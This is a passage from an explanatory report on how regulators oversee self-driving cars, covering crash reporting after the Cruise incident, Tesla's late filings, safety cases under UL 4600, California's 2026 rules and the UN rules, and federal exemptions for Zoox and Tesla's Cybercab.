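Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce, according to Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*. Three authorities then imposed financial penalties:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024. Cruise had offered $75,000.
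- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, in an agreement that deferred prosecution. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The admission to prosecutors went further than Quinn Emanuel had ten months earlier, when it concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead regulators. That is a good reason to treat a company's own inquiry as provisional, even one as detailed and critical as Quinn Emanuel's.

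GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so Cruise's silence with regulators was not the only cause. But Cruise had lost more than a year to the suspension while Waymo kept growing.

The three fines came to about $2.1 million, or roughly 0.02 per cent of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. A company that feared only fines would have had little reason to be open. The threat of losing a permit is much stronger, but it can also tempt a company to hide a crash. Cruise was asking the DMV to let it expand in San Francisco that week, and Welch reports that Vogt was determined to establish the service across the country before Waymo did. The DMV based its suspension partly on how the car had behaved, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had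 been open. To encourage candour, regulators would have to treat a company that reports a failure promptly more leniently than one that conceals it.

### How the Standing General Order works

NHTSA served its original crash reporting order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts three years. It covers automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance, including prototypes, on public roads.

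A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the driver had taken back control before impact. The deadline starts running when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company may not wait until it has verified the facts.

The 2025 amendment relaxed several requirements.

| Event | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
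|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Five days | Five days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
| Any other crash involving automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved |
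| Nothing to report | Monthly confirmation | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one car | Each reports | One report is normally enough |

*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley, reports earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether. NHTSA relaxed it instead, and its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays to meet the one-day deadline, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. NHTSA estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319, a difference equivalent to about six full-time jobs. Part of the fall comes from greater experience and better estimates.

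The Cruise case partly supports NHTSA's reasoning. NHTSA officials met the company the morning after the crash and had the full video that afternoon, and the one-day report contained less information than the video. But the written reports still mattered because they gave prosecutors a specific false account to act on. A reporting rule also has to work for companies that don't talk to regulators voluntarily.

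Dropping the tow-away requirement for driver assistance loses more information. A car can be too badly damaged to drive even though no airbag deployed and nobody went to hospital. If such crashes increased after a Tesla software update, NHTSA would no longer learn of it from these reports.

The order also has gaps that predate the amendment. Companies do not have to report their mileage or dangerous driving that harms nobody. For example, they do not have to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, or a Tesla that runs a red light, unless there is a crash.

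A company that fails to report fully and on time faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. If each late report counts as a separate violation, the penalty would take nearly 14 years to reach the maximum for one report and 50 days for 100 reports. Cruise paid $1.5 million, which suggests that actual penalties may be far below the maximum.

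### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order. Tesla had filed many reports "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025), although the rules generally required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of a crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

That October NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which listed more than 100 reports. The agency asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash and why the report was late. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and for confirmation that Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed.

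Tesla's explanation could be true. It learns of many crashes from data its cars transmit automatically, and a fault in that process could delay reports even if no one meant to hide them. But NHTSA could spot these delays only because Tesla eventually filed the reports, which included the crash dates. The same check cannot catch a crash that a company never reports. NHTSA also cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked Tesla why it had not reported it. Tesla may not have had to, because the order would not apply if no driver assistance was in use shortly before the crash.

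Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. That day, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the parts it had marked confidential from the public "in perpetuity". NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's explanation was correct or whether any reports were still missing.

The order also lets companies ask NHTSA to withhold three items in their crash reports: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. If all three are withheld, the public can still learn when and where a crash happened and how badly people were hurt, but not which software was driving, whether it was designed to drive there, or what it did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*,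 reported further deaths from the federal filings and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies with test permits to report their disengagements every year. Journalists used the figures to rank developers, although companies counted disengagements differently.

Ranking companies by disengagement rate would have been unreliable even if they had all counted disengagements the same way. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 1,000 times, 10 of them to prevent a collision. The second tells its drivers to wait, and they take over 100 times, 50 of them to prevent a collision. The first company's disengagement rate is ten times as high, but its software made a fifth as many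 dangerous mistakes. Publishing the rates would also give the first company a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer, which would make its tests more dangerous.

California abolished the reports when it revised its rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports provided no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". Such a failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

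The new measure no longer penalises developers for having cautious safety drivers, but it may leave out some of the most important mistakes. If an attentive safety driver had braked in time in Tempe, Uber could have argued that its software had misjudged Herzberg without malfunctioning, so there was nothing to report. The measure will be useful only if the DMV treats a serious misjudgement as a failure.

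California also requires companies to submit operating data monthly or quarterly, and the DMV can request information about a specific incident on public roads. The revised rules cover deployment as well as testing, which matters because Cruise had concluded in 2023 that the DMV's collision form, which includes a written narrative, applied only to test permits. Companies must also describe their safety case, the structured argument that their cars are safe enough.

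### The case for keeping some information private

Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, arguing that they would reveal trade secrets. It said they would show what data its cars record and transmit, and how its staff find and investigate crashes, which competitors could use to improve their own products without paying for the work. Tesla also wanted to protect vehicle identification numbers, which could reveal who owned a car.

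Some of this is persuasive. A rival has no right to Tesla's investigation methods, and NHTSA can remove the identification numbers without hiding anything about safety. It is much less clear why a description of a car turning across a cyclist's path should be secret. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and a list of its crashes, and still leads the American robotaxi market. It is also unclear why the secrecy should be permanent, since details of a software version usually lose their commercial value once the company replaces it.

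Tesla also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the information to "smear Tesla's brand". Companies have some reason to fear unfair coverage. Early news stories about the San Francisco crash blamed Cruise for the first impact and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders became so preoccupied with correcting this that they neglected everything else. But disclosure is partly meant to let accurate information affect a company's reputation, even when the effect is damaging.

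Another objection is that raw crash counts mislead. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, Marsh (2026) complains on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd that NHTSA's definition of a crash includes many events a manufacturer cannot influence. For example, a crash can count against a robotaxi's operator even if another driver hit the robotaxi while it was parked. NHTSA warns that companies sometimes recorded driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that relies on customer complaints.

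These are better arguments for collecting more data than for publishing less. A fleet with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has five times the crash rate of a fleet with 200 crashes in 100 million miles, but readers can't tell that without the mileage. The insurance researchers who studied Waymo's record had to discard more than half of the federal reports to make a fair comparison, and they could do so because the reports were public.

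Disclosure can also discourage useful testing. A developer that must publish every embarrassing event might do fewer supervised tests before removing its safety drivers, keep to easy roads or move to a state that requires less disclosure. It might also stop looking for near misses, because it cannot report what it has not recorded. A federal rule removes the incentive to change states, but not the others.

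The aviation industry pools confidential reports of minor incidents. A similar system would suit automated driving. The public would see data on crashes, mileage and serious traffic violations, while developers would report near misses in confidence to a regulator or an independent body, which could warn other developers. Some researchers propose full data sharing as a substitute for bystanders' consent. This system would give bystanders less information than that, but companies would have less reason to avoid recording their mistakes.

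Confidentiality did not stop the DMV from learning what happened in the Cruise case, since it could have demanded any recording on the morning after the crash. Its officials had no reason to ask because they did not know that the car had moved again and dragged a woman along the street. A rule that only required companies to answer questions would not have helped them. They needed Cruise to tell them about the dragging in words, without being asked.

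## Can a safety case stand in for missing standards?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Unlike a crash report, it is meant to show a regulator the developer's reasoning before something goes wrong. The developer writes it, and the regulator or an independent assessor checks it for flaws. Nobody has to decide in advance exactly how the car should brake or steer, so governments can use the method even though automated driving has no settled standard.

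### From reactors and oil platforms

British regulators developed safety cases for industries where one accident could kill many people but accidents were too rare to judge safety by counting them. After a fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Parliament required commercial reactor operators to hold licences. Under those licences, operators have to justify the safety of their plants in writing.

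The oil industry followed after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules about equipment. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that operators should have to show that they had found and controlled their own major hazards. Since the 1990s, the safety regulator has had to accept a company's safety case before the company can run a platform in British waters.

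Railway companies had to write safety cases from 1994, when the government was breaking up British Rail. In 2006 Britain replaced the safety cases with certificates based on each company's safety management system, the routines it uses to find and control risks.

The reasons for using safety cases on oil platforms also apply to self-driving cars. A detailed rule covers only the dangers its writers foresaw, so a company can obey every rule and still run a dangerous machine. The company also knows its own design better than any inspector does.

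### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim, which must be specific enough that it could turn out to be false. Engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as test results, calculations or maintenance records. In the argument, they explain why the evidence supports the claim. In a good safety case, they also list the doubts that could defeat the argument, which specialists call defeaters, and either answer each one or admit that it is still open.

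Take the claim that after a collision the car does not move while a person may be beneath it. The words "may be" are important because the car will often be unsure. Engineers could divide the claim like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence that would support it | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices every collision with a person | Track tests with dummies of several sizes, at different speeds and points of contact | A light contact may not register |
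| After a collision, the car assumes a person may be beneath it until it has good evidence otherwise | Simulated collisions in which the victim disappears from the sensors' view | The software may mistake the collision for a minor bump from the side |
| While the car makes that assumption, no other function can move it | Tests in which engineers trigger rerouting, pulling over and remote commands while the car is holding still | A later software update may add a function that ignores the hold |
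| Only someone who knows the space is clear can release the car | Exercises with remote assistants and fire crews | The cameras may not show the space under the car |

Cruise's car pulled over with a woman beneath it because it had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A reviewer could have found the danger without imagining that exact crash, by asking what the car would do if it misjudged where an impact came from. If it might pull over, the claim was false.

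The question is easier to think of in hindsight. Pulling over after a minor bump is usually right, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. An engineer could have written an equally sensible claim that the car clears the lane after a collision. That conflicts with a claim that the car stays still when someone is trapped, so the safety case's writers have to decide which takes priority. They also have to consider a car that stops on a railway crossing, where staying still could kill everyone on board.

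Tests can quantify part of the argument. If engineers test each of the first three narrower claims 300 times on a track and see no failures, then by the 3/n rule each failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent in those conditions. The chance that at least one of the three fails is then below about 3 per cent.

Multiplying the failure rates of two sensors is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss a trapped person 1 per cent of the time. An author who wanted a smaller figure might multiply the two rates and conclude that both miss her only once in 10,000. But a person under the car is out of sight of every sensor on the roof, so the true figure could be close to one in 100. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would not notice the mistake.

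### UL 4600

In April 2020 the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Philip Koopman led the drafting. UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not cover tests with a safety driver.

UL 4600 lists subjects that a safety case has to address, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance, software updates and people who misuse the car, and gives examples of hazards and bad arguments. A developer cannot skip a mandatory item without explaining why it does not apply to its vehicle. Unlike the federal brake standard, UL 4600 sets no pass-or-fail threshold for the car. The developer chooses its own measure of acceptable safety and has to defend the choice, so two companies could both conform to UL 4600 while their cars differed in safety.

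UL 4600 requires an assessor who is independent of the development team but may work for the same company. The assessor checks that the argument covers what it should and that the evidence supports it. A good assessment makes it harder for a developer to fool itself, but it does not certify that the car is safe.

The developer has to keep checking its safety case after the cars are on the road. Koopman and Wagner recommend doing this with the standard's safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. Suppose a developer claims that its remote assistants misidentify a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 requests. If it finds two mistakes in the first 500 requests, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody was hurt. The developer then has to fix the problem or withdraw the claim.

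### Aurora's published framework

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five broad claims support it:

- **Proficient.** The vehicle drives safely when everything is working.
- **Fail-safe.** It stays safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving.** The company finds problems in use and corrects them.
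- **Resilient.** The vehicle copes with misuse and with events nobody can avoid.
- **Trustworthy.** The company itself is fit to run it.

Each of these divides into narrower claims, and Aurora selects the ones that apply to a particular operation. A lorry with a safety driver needs a different set from one without.

Aurora also told investors what percentage of the safety case it had completed for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. This gave outsiders a sense of its progress, but reporting a percentage can encourage a company to mark claims as settled rather than look for new reasons to doubt them.

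Aurora declared its safety case complete in April 2025 and started driverless runs. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, which was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora said the truck could operate safely without the person. Outsiders could not tell from the outline who was right, because Aurora had published its claims but not the evidence about those parts.

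### California's rules of April 2026

California made safety cases compulsory on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The wording closely follows a definition in a British Ministry of Defence standard. A company must submit a description of its case when it applies for a permit, even for tests with a safety driver. It must describe its evidence on malfunctions, the limits of the design, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations.

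The law firm Covington counts 14 safety areas that the description has to address, including vehicle maintenance, the training of remote staff, and how the company investigates incidents. Four of these, including the operational design domain and misuse by passengers, do not apply to tests with a safety driver.

The rules leave much of the description's content optional. They list items that the description "shall" include in only four areas, and in most of the others they list items that it "may" include. On testing, for example, a company may describe how it looks for dangerous situations that nobody has yet identified, but it does not have to.

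The response after a crash is one of the stricter areas. The company must explain how it communicates the incident, supports the people involved and collects data, but the list does not mention how the car decides whether to move. A company could therefore address every listed item without considering the way Cruise's car failed, unless a reviewer asked about it.

California's DMV acknowledged in its statement of reasons that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for automated driving, so it left companies to state which standards and methods they had used. It based the 14 areas on the work of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. It decided not to require all the supporting evidence because this could be very long and technical. It can consult outside experts and request more information before it decides on a permit.

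A company must then get three permits in order, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and finally to deploy driverless vehicles. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the mileage required for the last permit.

| Minimum miles in autonomous mode | Light vehicles | Vehicles over 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 |
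| Without a driver, before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that must be in California | All | 200,000 |

Before testing on public roads, the company has to test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the roads it intends to use, and conclude that the vehicle is safe enough for them. It needs $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and it may not charge passengers during testing. For driverless tests, it must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If they tell it to keep its cars out of an area, it has two minutes to direct the fleet to leave or avoid that area.

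The 50,000 driverless miles required of a light vehicle, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two and a half hours, are far too few to prove that it is safe. If the vehicle injures no one over that distance, the 3/n rule excludes only injury-crash rates above about 60 per million miles. The human rate in RAND's figures is 0.77, so a car nearly 80 times as dangerous could plausibly pass. The miles can still expose common faults, but the state has to rely on the safety case to judge the rare and serious ones.

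### What industry and labour objected to

Carmakers opposed compulsory safety cases from an early draft of the rules. The state had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the carmakers' American trade association, wrote that developers sometimes change their software several times a day during testing. Companies also objected that nobody had defined "material", and the DMV dropped the requirement. Companies now submit a description with an application or when the department asks for one.

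This was a significant concession, because a software release can change how the car behaves without the state receiving a new safety case. A company needs a permit modification, with an updated description, only for seven specified kinds of change, such as different days of operation. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after a release that fell outside those seven. Requiring a new safety case after every update would have overwhelmed the DMV with paperwork, but the department could have required one after any change to a behaviour that protects children or people trapped by the car.

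SVLG, a Silicon Valley business association, complained in December 2025 that the state had not defined the criteria for choosing outside reviewers. CTA (2025), which represents technology companies, questioned whether the framework was workable. Others told the DMV that its definition of a safety case was broader than UL 4600's, and worried that reviewers would leak trade secrets. The department kept its definition and answered that contracts would bind reviewers to secrecy. Those contracts address leaks, but they do not settle who will be qualified to review a case or how the state will avoid reviewers with ties to the applicant.

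Truck drivers objected on different grounds. In August 2026, the California branch of the Teamsters union sued the DMV, asking a state court in Alameda County to order the repeal of the regulations that allow tests of heavy vehicles. According to Teamsters (2026), the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a procedure meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. The union also says the DMV claimed that automated trucks would eliminate no jobs, and that it failed to consider the danger to other motorists. In its complaint, quoted by Missoula Current, the union warns that the trucks could eventually replace more than 200,000 drivers.

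The economic argument does not depend on whether safety cases work. The union's safety argument cited Waymo's robotaxis, but they are weak evidence because their injury rates are well below those of human drivers. Its point about weight is stronger, because a loaded lorry can weigh 16 times as much as a car, giving it 16 times the energy at the same speed. Waymo's record on city streets cannot show that a different company's lorry is safe on a freeway.

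Days after the union sued, the DMV issued Aurora and Kodiak the first permits for testing heavy vehicles (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. As a candidate for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the heavy-vehicle rules. The robotaxi requirements came from the same rulemaking, so a repeal could affect them too, depending on its scope.

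### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted its first rules for fully automated driving, in two legal forms. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. Countries that vote for a Global Technical Regulation must consider it for their national law but need not adopt it.

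The main requirements, which Ben Gardner of the law firm Shoosmiths summarises, are similar in both. According to Gardner (2026), an automated vehicle has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, the manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system that covers the vehicle from design to the end of its use
- submit a safety case
- combine simulation, track tests and real driving, since no single method is sufficient
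- monitor its vehicles in use, and report safety incidents and system failures
- fit equipment that records safety data.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must examine the safety management system and that simulation tools must pass credibility tests. The second requirement matters because a company can simulate billions of miles cheaply even if the simulation is unrealistic.

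Unlike the new UN rules, UN Regulation 157, from 2020, gives formulas for when a car must avoid another vehicle that cuts in. Engineers could write those formulas because the regulation covers only one narrow task, keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. For the whole driving task, the UN negotiators chose the safety case over what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a "single, bright-line performance metric".

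Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but Gardner wrote two weeks later that the timing was unconfirmed. Governments normally have six months to object to a new regulation under the 1958 treaty. Regulation 157, also adopted in June, took effect the following January, so January 2027 is a reasonable guess for Regulation 185. The Global Technical Regulation will bind companies only where a country writes it into its own law. Gardner expects the UN rules to shape Great Britain's technical requirements under the Automated Vehicles Act.

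The UN standard is clearer than California's because it sets a careful human driver as the minimum, but it still leaves much to judgement. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, an approval authority would have to decide whether a careful driver would have passed that queue of parents at 17 mph. Manufacturers can also usually choose which country's authority to apply to, so mutual recognition is only as reliable as the least demanding authority.

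### The Nimrod and the danger of arguing for a conclusion

The strongest evidence against safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. On 2 September 2006 the surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

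Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the case without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger before anyone died.

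A developer of self-driving cars faces the same temptation. Its engineers have worked on the car for years, investors are waiting, and the company writes the case to get a permit. A good record makes the temptation stronger, because people easily assume that a fleet with few crashes has no serious faults left. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe instead.

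Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a reason to write better ones. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping the method but calling the documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would focus on danger, and making them short enough for the people who operate the machine to read and use. A company can also have a separate team try to refute its claims and report to the board, a check Uber lacked in Tempe.

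Detailed rules also have a poor record. Inspectors were using them to check the Piper Alpha oil platform before it exploded. Governments usually introduced safety cases along with new regulators and other reforms, so nobody has isolated their effect by comparing industries with and without them. The Nimrod review shows that a bad safety case can create false confidence, but not how often good ones have prevented accidents.

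### Who can check the argument?

An independent reader can catch some of the bias in a safety case, but only if that reader understands the machine. Britain's nuclear regulator employs hundreds of specialists and charges the industry for most of their work. The California DMV, which mainly licenses drivers and registers vehicles, charges $3,600 to process an application for a first testing permit. At $200 an hour, that would pay for 18 hours of an outside expert's time, very little for examining 14 areas of an unfamiliar system. The department has other money, but the rules allow it to consult experts without requiring it to.

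Few people have the expertise to review a safety case, and many of them work for or advise developers. Their reviews can still have value, since aviation and nuclear regulators also hire from the industries they oversee. But the state should at least disclose who reviewed each case and whether they had worked for the applicant.

The public can check even less. California lets companies keep confidential business information out of public records, so outsiders may never see the argument a permit depends on. A developer could publish its claim that its cars do not move while a person may be beneath them, along with the number of tests it had run and the doubts that remained, without helping a rival build a car. A fire chief who read that could ask how a crew is supposed to release the vehicle. Aurora published its claims while still competing with other developers, so the claims themselves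 do not need to be secret.

### How much risk is unreasonable?

A safety case cannot settle how much danger the public should accept, even if the company writes it honestly and an expert reviews it. Before allowing a deployment, the DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules do not define. Suppose a company shows that its cars will drive off with a person beneath them only once in 100 million miles. At Waymo's present mileage, that would happen about twice a year. One official might accept that rate because the fleet prevents many more injuries than that, while another might refuse because the company could remove the fault with a few weeks' work.

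British safety law gives officials more guidance. An operator has to keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth, so the official who wants the fault fixed would have the better argument. The Health and Safety Executive has also published rough limits. It would not normally tolerate an industry exposing a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year, and it treats risks below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. British safety cases replaced detailed rules about how to control hazards, but they still relied on the state to decide how much risk was acceptable.

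California could adopt similar limits, though they would not be enough to decide every case. A small test fleet could stay within a yearly limit even if its cars were very dangerous per mile, because residents would rarely encounter them. The state would also need a per-mile limit, and perhaps a separate one for pedestrians.

Defenders of the vague term can point out that courts have worked with "reasonable care" for centuries. Judges developed the meaning of that phrase case by case, in published judgments that later drivers, lawyers and insurers could read. The DMV could do something similar by publishing its reasons each time it grants, refuses or revokes a permit. If it keeps them private, a developer preparing an application, or a resident who objects to it, will have to guess how much risk the state considers reasonable.

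## Should permission come before the road, or enforcement after it?

California requires a company to get a permit before its cars drive themselves on public roads. The federal government mostly lets a company decide for itself that its car is legal, and the regulator steps in later if it disagrees or something goes wrong.

The best argument for requiring approval first is that a recall cannot help someone a car has already killed. Approval also requires the company, which has most of the evidence, to show that its car is safe enough. If officials have to prove that a car is dangerous, they start with less information, and the car usually stays on the road while they investigate.

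The best argument for enforcement after cars are on the road is that officials can write a good rule only when they know what can go wrong. A rule from 2009 might have required an attentive person behind every steering wheel, which would have ruled out the service Waymo now runs. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. People will blame them if they approve a car that kills someone, but nobody can identify the people who die because a safer car arrived late.

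American headlight rules show how long an outdated standard can last. Adaptive headlights dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle an oncoming driver. Europe, which approves cars before sale, allowed them years before the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The American lighting standard was written for separate high and low beams. Toyota asked NHTSA to change it in 2013, and the agency did so in 2022. The delay came from the standard's detailed requirements, and self-certification did not shorten it.

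In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits after an accident work better than safety regulation when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape being sued. Both sets of conditions apply to robotaxis. Developers know their software far better than any official, and Amazon or Alphabet can pay for a crash. But a start-up may not be able to, and a patient whose ambulance arrives late may never learn that a stalled robotaxi blocked it.

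### The federal tools

NHTSA has four main tools.

| Tool | When it applies | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Before sale | The company, but only to itself |
| Exemption | Before sale, if the design conflicts with a standard | The company, to NHTSA |
| Investigation | After certification, or when a fault is suspected | NHTSA, which can demand documents and sworn answers |
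| Recall | After the company or NHTSA finds a defect or a breach of a standard | NHTSA, if the company disputes it |

Under self-certification, a company may not legally certify a car if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect.

An exemption lasts two or three years. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a company must meet one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption serves the public interest. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year limits the damage if NHTSA makes a mistake. If 2,500 robotaxis each drive 150 miles a day, they cover about 137 million miles a year. At the urban human rate of about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, they would be in about three fatal crashes a year, while a million robotaxis would be in about 1,200.

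A company can use a software recall to repair a whole fleet without calling the cars in. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect heavy smoke. Waymo recalled thousands of cars that had driven through construction zones at speed, and suspended its freeway service, according to Claims Journal. These repairs are much faster than fitting new parts, but they come after the cars have made the mistake in traffic. Software also cannot add a missing brake pedal, the issue in the two main federal cases of 2026.

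### Zoox gets an exemption

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In 2022, Zoox certified that it met the federal standards. NHTSA questioned this, and the two were deadlocked for about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*.

In August 2025 Zoox accepted an exemption for demonstrations, which effectively ended the inquiry. According to Just Auto, the company had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met all federal standards. Zoox could give rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco, but NHTSA's terms barred it from charging for them.

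The commercial exemption followed in July 2026 and was the first for a purpose-built passenger robotaxi. NHTSA (2026) exempts Zoox until 31 July 2028 from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two kinds of occupant protection. NHTSA had to decide whether the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard.

This comparison does not cover how well the software drives. For example, NHTSA can ask whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a pedal, but not whether it notices a child in time to brake. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver. NHTSA added that it had no authority to require a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption.

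It did attach conditions to how Zoox operates, which Baker Donelson and Carrier Management describe:

- Trained remote assistants, all based in the United States, must be available whenever the cars are running.
- The cars may not operate in bad weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
- Zoox must publish maps of where it operates and may not sell the vehicles to the public.
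- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report monthly on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- It must report crashes within set periods, with video and any police report.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

NHTSA set these conditions in an "operational authorization", which it can tighten, withdraw, or widen as the technology matures. This resembles the gradual scaling that van de Poel recommends. The monthly reports also fill a gap in the Standing General Order, because Zoox must include a vehicle ticketed for passing a school bus even if it hits nobody.

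Critics doubted that Zoox had earned the exemption. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said there was "no data behind the promises" in its application, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The objection is fair about the driving, but the law did not require Zoox to prove that its software drove well. Reason, a libertarian magazine, worried instead that if NHTSA builds its oversight around the first company to get an exemption, later rules could favour that company over its rivals. Cyclists' and disability groups supported the application, while transport unions opposed it.

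NHTSA could impose these conditions only because Zoox had left out the pedals. If Zoox had put the same software in an ordinary car, it would have needed no exemption, and the agency could not have required monthly reports or banned driving in bad weather. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars face no such federal conditions. The strictest federal oversight of automated driving therefore depends on the design of the cabin, which has little to do with how well the car drives.

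### Tesla certifies the Cybercab

Rather than apply for an exemption, Tesla certified that the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, met every applicable standard, and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The agency estimates in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, though only a small number were in service at first. Condon (2026) notes in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that regulators examine only certifications they think may break the rules.

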